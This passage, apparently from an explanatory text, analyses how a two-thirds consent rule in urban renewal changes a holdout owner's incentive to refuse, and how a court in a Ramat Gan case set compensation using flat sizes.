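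The two-thirds rule reduces this danger, because a court can enforce the project against the remaining owners. But it also makes their refusals less informative. Suppose enough neighbours have signed, and Noa will get at least the 2.5 million offer even if she refuses. If a legal fight would cost her 50,000 and might win her 500,000 more, she should refuse whenever she thinks her chance of winning is above 10 per cent, whatever her old home is worth to her. If somebody else paid her costs, refusing would be a safe manipulation.

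A court can order a payment to an owner in this position, as the district court did in the Ramat Gan case. The court based its ruling on the sizes of the flats, which anyone can measure, so it didn't have to decide what the owner's old home meant to her or whether she was holding out.
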